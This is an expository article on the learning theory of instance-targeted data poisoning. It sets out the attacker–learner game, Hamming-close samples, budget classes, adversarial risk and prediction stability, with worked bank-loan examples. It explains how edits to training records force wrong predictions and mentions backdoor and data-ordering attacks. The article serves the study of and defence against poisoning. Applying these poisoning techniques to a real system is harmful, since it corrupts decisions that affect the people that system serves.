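# Instance-targeted data poisoning in learning theory: adversarial risk, Hamming-close samples and the attacker's budget

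## Learning from a sample that an attacker can edit

Instance-targeted data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters part of the training data to force a wrong prediction on one particular input. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the example of a loan applicant. A bank trains a classifier on records of past borrowers to accept or reject new applications. An applicant who expects a rejection, and who can change some of those records before training, may be able to reverse the decision. The applicant does not care how the tampering affects the bank's other decisions.

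Learning theory treats this situation as a game between an attacker and a learner, where a learner is any procedure that takes training data and returns a classifier. An example is a pair (x, y), in which x describes a case (a borrower's income and debts, say) and y is its label, 0 for "defaulted" or 1 for "repaid". The game, as Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, set it up, runs as follows:

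1. The attacker fixes a probability distribution D over labelled examples.
2. A sample S of n examples and one further test example (x, y) come independently from D.
3. The attacker sees both S and (x, y).
4. The attacker changes up to ηn of the examples in S, in any way at all, and so produces a poisoned sample S′.
5. The learner trains on S′ and predicts a label for x. The attacker wins if the prediction differs from y.

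The attacker's budget is the fraction η of the sample, or b = ηn examples. With 10,000 records and η = 0.01, the attacker may rewrite 100 of them. The learner does not receive D or x during training, and nothing in S′ marks the altered records. The attacker may know the full learning algorithm.

The game differs from the bank example in two ways. In the game, the attacker first chooses the distribution D, because the guarantees must hold for every D, whereas real attackers do not choose the population of borrowers. The attacker in the game also aims to cause an error, so the loan applicant fits that role only if he or she would in fact default. If a borrower who would repay tampers with the records just to be safe, the resulting label is correct, and the theory does not treat this as harm.

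### Background in learning theory

The standard theory of learning without an attacker is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It judges a learner against a hypothesis class H, a set of classifiers fixed in advance, such as all rules of the form "approve if income is at least a". The error of a classifier h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a fresh example from D. For every D on which some member of H has zero error, and for any small positive ε and δ, a PAC learner for H that is given enough examples must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a classifier whose error is at most ε. The δ allows for an unlucky sample, and the ε for rare cases that even a typical sample misses.

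Averaging over the draw of the sample as well gives a single number, the clean risk of a learner A:

Pr[ A(S)(x) ≠ y ], with S and (x, y) independent draws from D.

Here A(S) is the classifier that A returns when it trains on S. The word "clean" means that nobody has tampered with S.

The requirement above applies to the realizable setting, in which some classifier in H makes no errors on D. The agnostic setting drops this assumption. Two borrowers with identical files may then have different outcomes, and even the best classifier in H has some error, written OPT. The learner must achieve an error close to OPT.

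The number of examples a learner needs depends on how rich H is. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points with 0s and 1s, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinite if H shatters sets of every size.

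Thresholds on a line, which give label 1 to every x ≥ a, have VC dimension 1. The point 5 can get either label (from a = 4 or a = 6), but for any two points, no threshold gives 1 to the smaller and 0 to the larger. Intervals, which give label 1 to the points between two ends, have VC dimension 2. For the points 3 and 5, the interval [2, 6] contains both, [2, 4] contains only 3, [4, 6] contains only 5, and [7, 8] contains neither. For any three points, no interval gives label 1 to only the smallest and largest, because an interval that contains those two also contains the middle one.

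A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) restates this classical fact for the noisy models below. The simplest general method is empirical risk minimisation, which outputs a member of H with the fewest errors on the sample. In the realizable setting, its error is about d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. In the agnostic setting, the best achievable excess error over OPT is of order √(d/n). Both go to zero as the sample grows, but more data does not reduce the influence of an attacker with a fixed η in the same way, because the attacker's budget b grows in proportion to n.

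The distinction between proper and improper learners matters for algorithms that resist poisoning. A proper learner always outputs a member of H, while an improper learner may output any function. Learners usually obtain functions outside H by taking a vote among its members. For example, if H is the class of intervals, a majority vote of [0, 2], [1, 5] and [4, 6] gives label 1 to the points that lie in at least two of them. These points make up [1, 2] and [4, 5], whose union is not an interval.

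### What knowing the test point changes

PAC guarantees assume that the test point is independent of the training sample. A fresh x has no influence on the classifier, so a classifier with 1% error misclassifies x with probability 1%. Chornomaz and colleagues point out that a targeted edit breaks this independence, because the edited sample S′ depends on x. The classifier trained on S′ may still have 1% error over the whole population, yet misclassify the targeted x every time.

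Suppose a bank approves applicants above a single income cutoff, which it sets to make the fewest errors on its records of past borrowers. In those records, everyone below some income defaulted and everyone above it repaid. Take an applicant below the cutoff, with k past borrowers between the applicant's income and the cutoff, all of whom defaulted. The attacker relabels these records as "repaid", starting with the lowest incomes. Once more than half of the k records are relabeled, a cutoff below the applicant's income fits the data better than the old one, and the bank approves the loan. An attacker who can change b records can therefore flip the decision for anyone with fewer than 2b records between them and the cutoff. No other choice of b changes works against an applicant with more records in between, because each change alters the difference in errors between two cutoffs by at most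 two.

The attacker can get a loan for any one applicant in the band directly below the cutoff, which contains a fraction of about 2η of the population. By symmetry, the attacker can also cause the refusal of any one applicant in a band of the same probability directly above the cutoff. With η = 0.01, roughly 4% of applicants are open to attack. An attacker who had to edit the records before knowing the applicant could move the cutoff in only one direction, and would cause errors on about 2% of applicants.

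Knowing the test point only doubles the damage an attacker can do for thresholds, but in other cases it can do far more. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) study an attacker who can only add correctly labelled examples to the sample, in any number. In one of their cases, the points lie in [0, 1], the true label is 0 everywhere, and the learner assigns label 1 to the longest open interval that contains no example labelled 0. This rule looks poor, but it makes no errors on the sample, and its overall error is small because, with many examples, every gap between neighbouring ones holds little probability. Correct additions can only make the gaps narrower. But every new test point lies in some gap, and the attacker can add examples to the other gaps until that one is the longest, so that the learner labels the test point 1. If D puts no probability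 on single points, every test point is open to this attack, even though each poisoned classifier errs only on a small part of [0, 1].

A small change to the learner's rule removes the problem. If the learner outputs the shortest closed interval that contains the positive examples, and the empty interval when there are none, an attacker who adds correctly labelled examples gains nothing beyond the learner's ordinary error of about 1/n. Two learners for the same class can therefore both make no errors on the sample and still be at opposite extremes of vulnerability. Low clean risk is no evidence of safety against a targeted attack, and a bound on vulnerability has to account for how the learner responds to data in general.

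In general, no learner can protect every test point. A finite sample leaves some errors even without an attacker, and in the threshold example the attacker's budget is always enough to change the decision for an applicant close enough to the cutoff. Hanneke and colleagues therefore ask for a learner that is right with high probability over the draw of the test example, even though the attacker sees that example before choosing the edit. This guarantee bounds the share of applicants whom an attacker could successfully target, but neither the bank nor a particular applicant can tell from it alone whether that applicant is in that share.

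### From malicious noise to targeted attacks

Researchers began studying hostile training data almost as early as PAC learning. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, considered samples in which each example has a fixed, independent probability η of being chosen arbitrarily by an adversary. In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how much of this malicious noise learners can tolerate for various classes. They were motivated partly by ordinary faults, such as a careless teacher or a faulty transmission line, and chose a worst-case adversary because real faults seldom have a convenient statistical form. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows D, the correct classifier and the internal state of the learner. Kearns and Li also remarked that their results carry over to a stronger adversary, who may modify a fixed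 fraction of the sample in any manner, which is the kind of edit the five-step game allows.

Under malicious noise, the adversary controls a random subset of the examples. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) instead lets the adversary see the whole sample, choose which examples to remove and replace them with arbitrary ones. The number of replacements follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and η, and so has mean ηn. In the bank's case, a malicious adversary would receive a random 1% of the records, most of them far from the cutoff, whereas a nasty one could choose records near it.

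How much the extra freedom helps the attacker depends on what the learner knows about the distribution. Blanc and colleagues proved that, for efficient learners that must handle every distribution, tolerance of malicious noise can be converted into tolerance of nasty noise at the same rate, with roughly η additional error. But under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are classes for which efficient learners that need to succeed on only one known distribution can tolerate a rate of malicious noise that exceeds the tolerable rate of nasty noise by an arbitrarily large factor. With unlimited computing time, empirical risk minimisation keeps the error proportional to η in both models for every class of finite VC dimension. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that the best constant for nasty noise is 2 with deterministic classifiers and 3/2 with randomised ones.

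Neither adversary knows the test point. The idea of an attacker who targets a particular point came from computer security, where Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks on learning systems, using a network intrusion detector as their running example. They separated causative attacks, which influence the training data, from exploratory ones, which only probe the finished system. They also placed attacks on a scale from targeted, where the attacker wants one specific intrusion to pass the detector, to indiscriminate, where any undetected intrusion will do. They suggested randomisation as a defence against targeted attacks in particular, because such attacks depend on the exact position of the decision boundary near one point. They called their proposed defences speculative and noted that randomisation would also raise the system's ordinary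 error. Randomness later turned out to be essential in the agnostic version of the game.

Theorists studied targeted attacks before they had a theory of learning under such attacks. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), among others, analysed p-tampering, in which each training example independently becomes open to tampering with probability p, and the attacker may replace those examples with other correctly labelled ones. These researchers examined how much an attacker can raise the probability of failure on a given test point. They did not address what fraction of all test points is vulnerable, which is the quantity a learner would want to control.

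In 2021, Blum and colleagues defined the attackable rate, the probability of drawing a test point on which an attacker can force a mistake by adding correctly labelled examples. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (2021), instead gave the attacker a budget and allowed the changed examples to have wrong labels. They describe their main attack, replacing up to b examples, as essentially the targeted version of nasty noise. Their positive results cover budgets that become a vanishing fraction of the sample as n grows. Hanneke and colleagues (2022) and Chornomaz and colleagues (2025) studied how the error depends on η and d when η stays fixed and the error no longer tends to zero.

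Several other attacks have similar names. In a test-time attack, the attacker leaves the training data intact and perturbs the input x after training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model errs on inputs with a certain pattern, then adds that pattern to an input after training. In a subpopulation attack, the attacker knows only the group from which the test point will come. In a model-targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the learner produce a particular model that the attacker has chosen. Definitions of targeted poisoning also vary. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) describes the aim as changing one prediction while changing the overall loss as little as possible, which would help an attacker escape notice. The five-step game has no such condition, so its attacker may ruin the classifier on all other inputs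 as long as the prediction on x is wrong.

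## Hamming-close samples and what the budget counts

To prove bounds on the attacker in the five-step game, theorists need an exact rule for which poisoned samples S′ are within reach of a clean sample S. The usual rule rests on the Hamming distance, which Hanneke and colleagues define for two samples of equal size as the number of positions at which they differ:

d_H(S, S′) = the number of positions i, from 1 to n, with S_i ≠ S′_i.

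Two samples are η-close if d_H(S, S′) ≤ ηn. The ball B_η(S) is the set of all samples η-close to S, so it contains every sample the attacker could give the learner. Chornomaz and colleagues divide the distance by n and compare it with η, which gives the same ball.

Suppose the bank has only five records, each with an income in thousands of dollars and a label:

S = (20, 0), (35, 0), (50, 1), (65, 1), (80, 1).

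With η = 0.4, the attacker has two edits.

| Poisoned sample | Distance from S | In the ball? |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 0), (35, 1), (50, 1), (65, 1), (80, 1) | 1 | yes |
| (90, 1), (35, 0), (50, 1), (65, 1), (80, 1) | 1 | yes |
| (35, 0), (20, 0), (50, 1), (65, 1), (80, 1) | 2 | yes |
| (20, 1), (35, 1), (50, 0), (65, 1), (80, 1) | 3 | no |
| (35, 0), (50, 1), (65, 1), (80, 1), (20, 0) | 5 | no |
| (20, 0), (35, 0), (50, 1), (65, 1) | undefined | no |

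An edit replaces a whole record. Turning (20, 0) into (90, 1) changes both the income and the label but counts as one edit, the same as relabelling (35, 0). The attacker may also insert a copy of a record that is already in the sample. If ηn is not a whole number, the budget is rounded down, so η = 0.5 would also allow two edits here.

This definition depends on the order of the records. Moving (20, 0) from the front of the list to the back shifts every record and gives a distance of 5, although the bank still holds the same five records. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) instead define distance as one minus the fraction of records that the two samples share, which ignores order. The rearranged list is at distance zero from S by that measure.

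If n < 1/η, then ηn < 1 and the attacker cannot change any records. The ball contains only S, and the game reduces to ordinary learning, which is why theorems in this area assume n ≥ 1/η. With η = 0.01, the sample must contain at least 100 records before the attacker can change one. Keeping the sample small is still no defence, because the ordinary excess error in the agnostic setting is of order √(d/n), which exceeds √(dη) when n < 1/η. The sharp cutoff also requires a fixed budget. Under nasty noise, where the number of edits is random, an attacker facing 50 records with η = 0.01 has about a 40% chance of getting at least one edit.

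The ball is usually too large to search. If an income can be any real number, a single edit has infinitely many possible outcomes. Rounding incomes to whole dollars does not help much. With 1,000 records, ten edits and incomes up to 100,000, the ball contains more than 10⁷⁶ samples. Even an attacker who can only flip ten labels has more than 10²³ options. A learner therefore cannot check a prediction by retraining on every sample in the ball. Hanneke and colleagues note that, for this reason, it may be impossible to compute the exact number of edits a prediction can withstand. Some learners allow a shortcut. For the bank's income cutoff, counting the records between the applicant and the cutoff was enough.

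### Five classes of attack

An attacker who cannot replace records may still be able to alter the data in other ways. A customer who disputes a default might get a label changed, and a group of people who take out small loans can add records. Gao and colleagues define five classes of attack, each with a budget b.

| Class | What the attacker may do | Size of the poisoned sample |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing | exchange up to b examples for arbitrary ones | n |
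| Label flipping | change up to b labels and leave each x as it is | n |
| Adding | insert up to b arbitrary examples | n to n + b |
| Removing | delete up to b examples | n − b to n |
| Adding-or-removing | delete up to b examples and insert up to b | n − b to n + b |

Label flipping is a special case of replacing where the new example keeps the old x. Replacing is a special case of adding-or-removing, since the attacker can delete b examples and insert b others. Adding alone and removing alone also fall under adding-or-removing, but not under replacing, which keeps n fixed. Gao and colleagues regard the fixed size as the only real limitation of replacing. Their positive results also hold for adding-or-removing, because the proofs depend only on how much of the data the learner uses is unchanged.

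A guarantee against one class of attackers also holds against every class it contains, and an attack that works in one class also works in any class that contains it. For example, Hanneke and colleagues' lower bound for the realizable setting uses an attacker who only relabels copies of the test point, so it applies to both label flipping and replacing. Blum and colleagues' clean-label attacker belongs to the adding class and has no limit on b, but can add only correctly labeled examples.

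An attacker who can only add examples can often imitate a replacement by adding two. Blanc and colleagues study learners that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding both (x, 0) and (x, 1) to the sample never changes their output. Empirical risk minimisation has this property if it breaks ties consistently, because every classifier errs on exactly one example of the pair. Against such a learner, adding (35, 1) has the same effect as deleting the record (35, 0), and adding (35, 1) a second time has the same effect as flipping that record's label.

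Blanc and colleagues used this idea to convert efficient learners that ignore contradictions into learners that tolerate nasty noise. If the original learner tolerates malicious noise at rate η on a fixed distribution, the converted learner tolerates nasty noise at any chosen rate below η/2. They also proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the factor of two is unavoidable. Learners that use contradictions can sometimes do better against malicious noise because, when a perfect classifier exists, a pair such as (35, 0) and (35, 1) shows that one of the two records is false.

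Papers also count changes in different units. Levine and Feizi (2020) count each insertion and each deletion as one change in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, so a replacement or a flipped label counts as two. A guarantee against 100 of their changes covers only 50 replacements. In Gao and colleagues' adding-or-removing class, a budget of 100 allows 100 deletions and 100 insertions, which is 200 changes by Levine and Feizi's count.

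### Reordering the sample

In all five classes, Gao and colleagues also let the attacker put the final sample in any order. Their replacing attacker can therefore reach samples outside B_η(S), and can move (20, 0) to the back of the five-record list without using any of the budget. Reordering has no effect on a learner that ignores order, but it matters if the learner cuts the sample into consecutive blocks and trains a separate model on each, as the main algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues does. If the attacker can't reorder the sample, b edits affect at most b blocks, but an attacker who can reorder it can sort the records by income, so that each model is trained on only a narrow range of incomes, without falsifying any record.

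The bank cannot solve this by sorting the records before it cuts them into blocks. If the attacker replaces (20, 0) with (90, 1), all the other records move up one place in the sorted list, so one edit can alter every block. Learners avoid the problem by using a hash of each record's content to assign it to a block.

Order can matter in practice because stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts the model after each small batch of examples. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues changed only the order in which a model received its training examples (*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, 2021). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, reordering individual examples lowered their classifier's test accuracy from about 91% to between 26% and 31%. Reordering whole batches lowered it to about 79%, but made almost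 no difference on a news classification task. These attackers interfered with the training process and could choose a new order for each pass through the data. A learner that reliably shuffles its own data would undo any order an attacker gave the stored file.

### How the budget grows with the sample

Gao and colleagues treat the budget as a function of the sample size, and how well a learner can do depends on how fast the budget grows. The table shows b, with η in brackets, when the budget is a fixed count, a count that grows like √n, or a fixed fraction of the sample.

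| n | b = 10 | b = √n | η = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 31 (3.1%) | 10 (1%) |
| 100,000 | 10 (0.01%) | 316 (0.32%) | 1,000 (1%) |
| 10,000,000 | 10 (0.0001%) | 3,162 (0.032%) | 100,000 (1%) |

A fixed count describes an attacker with a limited number of accounts at the bank. A fixed fraction describes one who controls a constant share of the branches that send in records. With b = √n, the number of poisoned records grows without limit, but their share of the sample shrinks towards zero. At n = 1,000 this attacker can poison more records than one who controls 1% of the sample. The two budgets are equal at n = 10,000, and above that the 1% attacker can poison more.

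A simple defence by Gao and colleagues shows why the share of examples an attacker can poison matters more than the number. The learner picks about √(n/b) examples at random and trains only on those. Each pick is poisoned with probability at most b/n, so the chance that the selection contains any poisoned example is at most √(b/n). If b = √n, the learner can use more data at lower risk as n grows, from about 6 examples with a risk of up to 18% at n = 1,000 to about 56 examples with a risk below 2% at n = 10,000,000. If the share η = b/n stays at 1%, the learner gets 10 examples and a risk of up to 10% at every sample size. The defence requires that the attacker cannot see which examples the learner will pick.

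### The share of the examples that matter

An attacker with 1% of the sample may control most of the evidence about one applicant. Suppose the bank knows only each borrower's occupation. There are d equally common occupations, and H contains every way of labelling them, so its VC dimension is d. Each occupation supplies about n/d of the records. An attacker who knows the applicant's occupation can spend the whole budget there, and so controls up to a fraction

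ηn / (n/d) = ηd

of the records for that occupation. With 10,000 records, η = 0.01 and 20 occupations, the attacker can rewrite 100 of about 500 relevant records, or 20%. With 100 occupations, there are only about 100 relevant records and the attacker can rewrite all of them. Chornomaz and colleagues use the same calculation to explain why d and η appear as a product in their bound on the excess error. Uncommon cases are the most exposed, because the attacker can replace all the direct evidence about any point that occurs at most ηn times in the sample.

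The calculation assumes that records from other occupations don't help predict the label, which is not always true. For the income cutoff, the relevant records included those of everyone between the applicant and the cutoff. Chornomaz and colleagues point out that even with separate occupations, a learner might infer something about one from the others if the attacker chooses a distribution that links them. Their lower bound therefore requires a distribution in which the other occupations carry no such information.

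### What the attacker and the learner know

The theory covers every sample in the ball, whether or not a real attacker could find the harmful ones. The attacker already knows S, the test example and the learner, and in effect also has unlimited computing power. In some results, the attacker also sees the learner's random choices. A guarantee against this attacker also protects against a less informed one, such as a borrower who has seen only a few of the bank's records, but the lower bounds may be too pessimistic for that borrower.

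The main learning algorithms take η as an input. The block-based algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues cuts the sample into about 7ηn blocks and takes a vote among the models trained on them. With 10,000 records and an assumed η of 1%, there are 700 blocks of about 14 records each. The vote can tolerate a budget slightly above 1%, but an attacker with more than 350 edits, or 3.5% of the sample, can reach over half of the blocks and may be able to decide any prediction. Setting η too high also does harm. At 5%, the blocks shrink to about three records, and the models trained on them are much less accurate.

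Chornomaz and colleagues' learner also depends on η. It picks a classifier at random, favoring those that make few errors on the sample, and it favors them more strongly when the assumed η is smaller. If the assumed value is too low, the choice follows the sample too closely, and the attacker's edits influence it more.

Statisticians face the same difficulty in robust estimation, which means estimating a quantity such as a mean from partly corrupted data. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, found a general way around it. Their method runs an estimator for a series of assumed corruption levels, each with its own error bound. Two estimates are compatible if the distance between them is at most the sum of their bounds. The method finds the lowest level whose estimate is compatible with the estimates for all higher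 levels, and returns that estimate. Its error is at most about three times the bound for the true level. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024), knowing η makes little difference in most estimation problems, but there are exceptions, such as when the covariance of the data is also unknown.

This method does not carry over directly to targeted attacks because it relies on distances between estimates, and two predictions for one applicant can only agree or conflict. Jain and colleagues limit their result to estimation and leave other learning problems open. For targeted attacks, Balcan and colleagues instead have the learner attach to each prediction the largest η for which it can guarantee that the prediction is correct, provided that the true classifier is in H. The bank then does not have to fix η in advance, but it still has to judge whether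 an attacker could have exceeded the stated value.

In many applications, nobody can reliably bound the number of poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, note that an attacker can keep posting pages for a web scraper to collect, or pose as many different users. They propose limiting the attacker's time instead. Every record carries a date that the attacker cannot set directly, and the attacker may insert or delete any number of records, but only while the attack is under way. The budget is either the time between the start of the attack and the end of data collection, or the time between the first and the last poisoned record. A bank that learns an intruder had access to its systems for two weeks could use such a budget without knowing how many records the intruder changed.

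## Adversarial risk, and why robust learning means minimising it

The ball B_η(S) contains every sample that the attacker could give the learner. To measure how often one of those samples causes a mistake, Hanneke and colleagues define the adversarial risk of a learner A:

Pr[ some S′ in B_η(S) has A(S′)(x) ≠ y ], with S and (x, y) independent draws from D.

The probability is over the clean sample S of n examples and the test example (x, y). A(S′)(x) is the label the learner gives the test point after training on the poisoned sample S′, and y is the true label. The word "some" in the formula accounts for the attacker, because a draw counts as a failure if even one sample in the ball leads to a wrong prediction.

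The clean risk has the same form, with S in place of S′. Since S belongs to its own ball, every mistake the learner makes when trained on S also counts towards the adversarial risk. The ball grows with η, so the adversarial risk cannot decrease as η increases.

For a deterministic learner, the adversarial risk is the probability that the best possible attacker wins the five-step game. If the ball contains an S′ with A(S′)(x) ≠ y, the attacker can find it, because they know S, (x, y) and the learning algorithm. They can then submit it and make the learner err on x. Conversely, if an attacker has forced a mistake on x, the sample they submitted is such an S′, because the budget restricts them to the ball. So no attacker can win more often than the adversarial risk, and one who submits a harmful S′ whenever one exists wins exactly that often. Robust learning therefore means minimising the adversarial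 risk, because this limits every attacker's chance of winning.

Gao and colleagues give an equivalent definition of adversarial risk based on the robustness of individual test examples. An example's robustness is the smallest number of edits to the training set that makes the learner err on it, which is zero if the learner already errs when trained on clean data. The adversarial risk at budget b is the probability that a random test example has robustness b or less.

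### A separate edit for each test point

In the definition, the test example comes first and S′ second, so the attacker may use a different S′ for every x. An untargeted attacker has to choose one S′ before the test example is known, and achieves at most

the average over S of the largest value, among all S′ in B_η(S), of Pr[ A(S′)(x) ≠ y ],

where the probability is now over (x, y) alone. This quantity is never larger than the adversarial risk, and it can be far smaller.

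Suppose the bank that knows only occupations has 10,000 records and 20 equally common occupations, and everyone in an occupation has the same outcome. The learner gives each applicant the majority label among past borrowers in the same occupation. Each occupation has about 500 records, so the attacker must relabel about 251 of them to reverse its majority. With η = 0.03, the attacker can make 300 edits, which is enough for any one occupation but not for two. An untargeted attacker can therefore cause errors on one occupation, or 5% of applicants. A targeted attacker knows the applicant's occupation before making the edits and can reverse that occupation's majority, so the adversarial risk is almost 100%.

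*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives an example in which an attacker who relabels slightly more than a fraction ε/2 of the sample can force empirical risk minimisation to return a classifier with error at least ε. The untargeted figure follows this pattern, since relabelling slightly more than 2.5% of the records produces an error of 5%. The targeted attacker does no more damage than this to any single classifier, so a bank that measured a classifier's accuracy on clean data would see only a modest decline.

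### Why the risk belongs to the learner

A classifier on its own has an error rate but no adversarial risk under poisoning, because the attack happens before the classifier exists. Gao and colleagues therefore define adversarial risk for learners, since a learner usually returns a different classifier when the data change.

Two learners can return the same classifier on clean data and have very different adversarial risks, so the risk can't be determined by examining that classifier alone. In the occupation example, suppose a memorising learner looks up the first record with the applicant's occupation and repeats its label. All clean records for an occupation agree, so this learner and the majority learner return the same perfect classifier. At η = 0.01, the attacker has 100 edits, too few to reverse a majority among about 500 records, so the majority learner's adversarial risk is practically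 zero. The memorising learner's adversarial risk is practically 100%, because a single edit to the right record reverses its prediction for any given applicant.

This affects the choice of benchmark in the agnostic setting. In a test-time attack, the classifier is fixed before the attacker acts, so each classifier in H has its own adversarial risk, and the learner can compete with the lowest one. Under poisoning, adversarial risk is not defined for individual classifiers in H, so Gao and colleagues compare the learner's risk under attack with OPT, the error of the best classifier in H when there is no attack.

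They also consider competing with the best adversarial risk. This risk is a property of learners, not hypotheses, so the benchmark would have to be the lowest adversarial risk that any learner achieves on D, a criterion they call "arguably unnatural". The rival learner may depend on D, so it can ignore its data and always return the best classifier in H. Edits to the data don't affect it, so its adversarial risk is OPT. No proper learner can do better, because its clean risk is already at least OPT. The benchmark for proper rivals is therefore the clean OPT again. An improper rival could return the best classifier of any kind, which would only make the benchmark harder to meet.

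### Clean risk and instability

An attacker can win in two ways. The learner may already be wrong about x, or it may be right until an edit changes its prediction. Hanneke and colleagues separate the two by defining a quantity that ignores the true label:

Pr[ some S′ in B_η(S) has A(S′)(x) ≠ A(S)(x) ].

This is the probability that some edit within budget changes the prediction, and it is convenient to call it the instability of the learner. A learner has good prediction stability when its instability is low. Hanneke and colleagues state that

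max(clean risk, instability) ≤ adversarial risk ≤ clean risk + instability,

and leave the proof to the reader. It takes three steps.

1. **Clean risk ≤ adversarial risk.** If A(S)(x) ≠ y, then S itself is a harmful member of the ball.
2. **Instability ≤ adversarial risk.** Suppose that some S′ in the ball has A(S′)(x) ≠ A(S)(x). The two predictions differ, so they cannot both equal y. Whichever is wrong comes from a sample in the ball, either S′ or S.
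3. **Adversarial risk ≤ clean risk + instability.** Suppose that some S′ in the ball has A(S′)(x) ≠ y. If A(S)(x) ≠ y, the learner errs on clean data. Otherwise A(S)(x) = y, so A(S′)(x) differs from A(S)(x) and the prediction is unstable. The probability that at least one of the two events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

The steps also give an exact formula for the adversarial risk. The attacker can win exactly when the learner errs on clean data or its prediction is unstable, so the adversarial risk is the clean risk plus the instability, minus the probability that both occur. Both occur at test points that the learner gets wrong on clean data but would get right after some edit.

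A learner needs both low clean risk and low instability. One that predicts "defaulted" for everybody has zero instability, because it ignores the data, but if half of all borrowers repay, its clean risk and adversarial risk are both 50%. The memorising learner has a clean risk of practically zero, but an instability of practically 100% from one edit. In both cases the larger of the two quantities determines the adversarial risk. Much of the work on robust learners involves accepting more of one quantity to reduce the other. Partition and vote, for example, trains each of its models on less data so that a few edits cannot change the outcome of the vote, but this lowers accuracy.

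The same distinction exists for test-time attacks. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) contrast definitions that require the attacked prediction to be wrong with definitions that only require it to change. They note that the two become very close in many natural settings. The inequalities above imply the same for poisoning when the clean risk is small.

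### A majority vote over 101 labels

The quantities can be computed exactly when all borrowers have identical files, so there is only one point x and only the labels vary. Chornomaz and colleagues call this the poisoned coin problem, since each label is like the toss of a biased coin. Let p be the probability that a borrower repays, and suppose the bank has n = 101 records and predicts the majority label. With η = 0.05, ηn is 5.05, so the attacker can make b = 5 edits.

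Only the number K of repayments in the clean sample matters. The bank predicts 1 ("repaid") when K is at least 51, and the attacker can move K up or down by at most five.

| Repayments K | Prediction on clean data | Predictions the attacker can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 45 | 0 | 0 only |
| 46 to 50 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 51 to 55 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 56 to 101 | 1 | 1 only |

When K is between 46 and 55, the attacker can choose the prediction, and so wins whatever the true label is. These are only ten of the 102 possible values of K, but most lists of labels fall in this range when p is near one half. Of the 2¹⁰¹ possible lists, 68% have between 46 and 55 repayments. For any other K, no edit within the budget changes the prediction, so the attacker wins only if the bank would have been wrong without an attack.

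The instability is therefore the probability that K lies between 46 and 55. The adversarial risk is the instability plus the probability that either K is at least 56 and the new borrower defaults, or K is at most 45 and the new borrower repays. The binomial distribution gives the following values.

| p | OPT | Clean risk | Instability | Adversarial risk | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50.0% | 68.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% |
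| 0.55 | 45% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 71.2% | 26.2% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 40.4% | 14.9% | 49.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 30.0% | 0.1% | 30.0% | under 0.1% |

At p = 0.6, the bank's clean risk is almost the best possible, but five edits raise its error by nearly nine percentage points, to about 49%. The clean risk and the instability add up to about 55% because about 6% is counted in both. At p = 0.7, the majority is nearly always too large for five edits to reverse, so the attacker gains almost nothing.

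The clean risk barely reflects this difference in exposure to attack. It exceeds OPT by less than half a percentage point at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.7, and it equals OPT exactly at p = 0.5, where the attacker does the most damage. The damage depends on how far a typical sample lies from the point where the prediction changes.

### Algorithmic stability

Learning theorists were measuring how learners respond to small changes in the data long before they studied targeted poisoning. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, wanted to bound the difference between a classifier's error on its training data and its true error, and showed that this difference is small when no single example has much influence. They defined several kinds of stability, each for the removal of one example:

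- **Hypothesis stability:** for each fixed position in the sample, removing the example there changes the loss on a random test example by at most β on average.
- **Pointwise hypothesis stability:** the same, but with the loss measured on the example removed.
- **Error stability:** for every sample and position, removing the example changes the overall error by at most β.
- **Uniform stability:** for every sample, position and test example, removing the example changes the loss by at most β.

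Replacing one example changes the loss of a learner with uniform stability β by at most 2β, since a replacement is a removal followed by an addition.

Hypothesis stability is closest in form to prediction stability, because both average over the sample and the test point. Hanneke and colleagues compare prediction stability with a version in which a fresh random example replaces the one at a fixed position. They point out that prediction stability is stricter because the attacker may choose the position after seeing x and may change up to ηn examples. The attacker can also insert any example, whereas a fresh draw from D is usually harmless.

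The memorising learner shows how much these conditions matter. Deleting one record from the clean occupation data changes no prediction, because the next record for that occupation has the same label. Replacing it with a fresh random record changes nothing either. The learner therefore has almost perfect hypothesis stability, yet an attacker can reverse any chosen prediction with a single false record. Error stability is no substitute, because it measures only total error. The classifiers before and after an edit can have the same error rate and still disagree about the targeted applicant.

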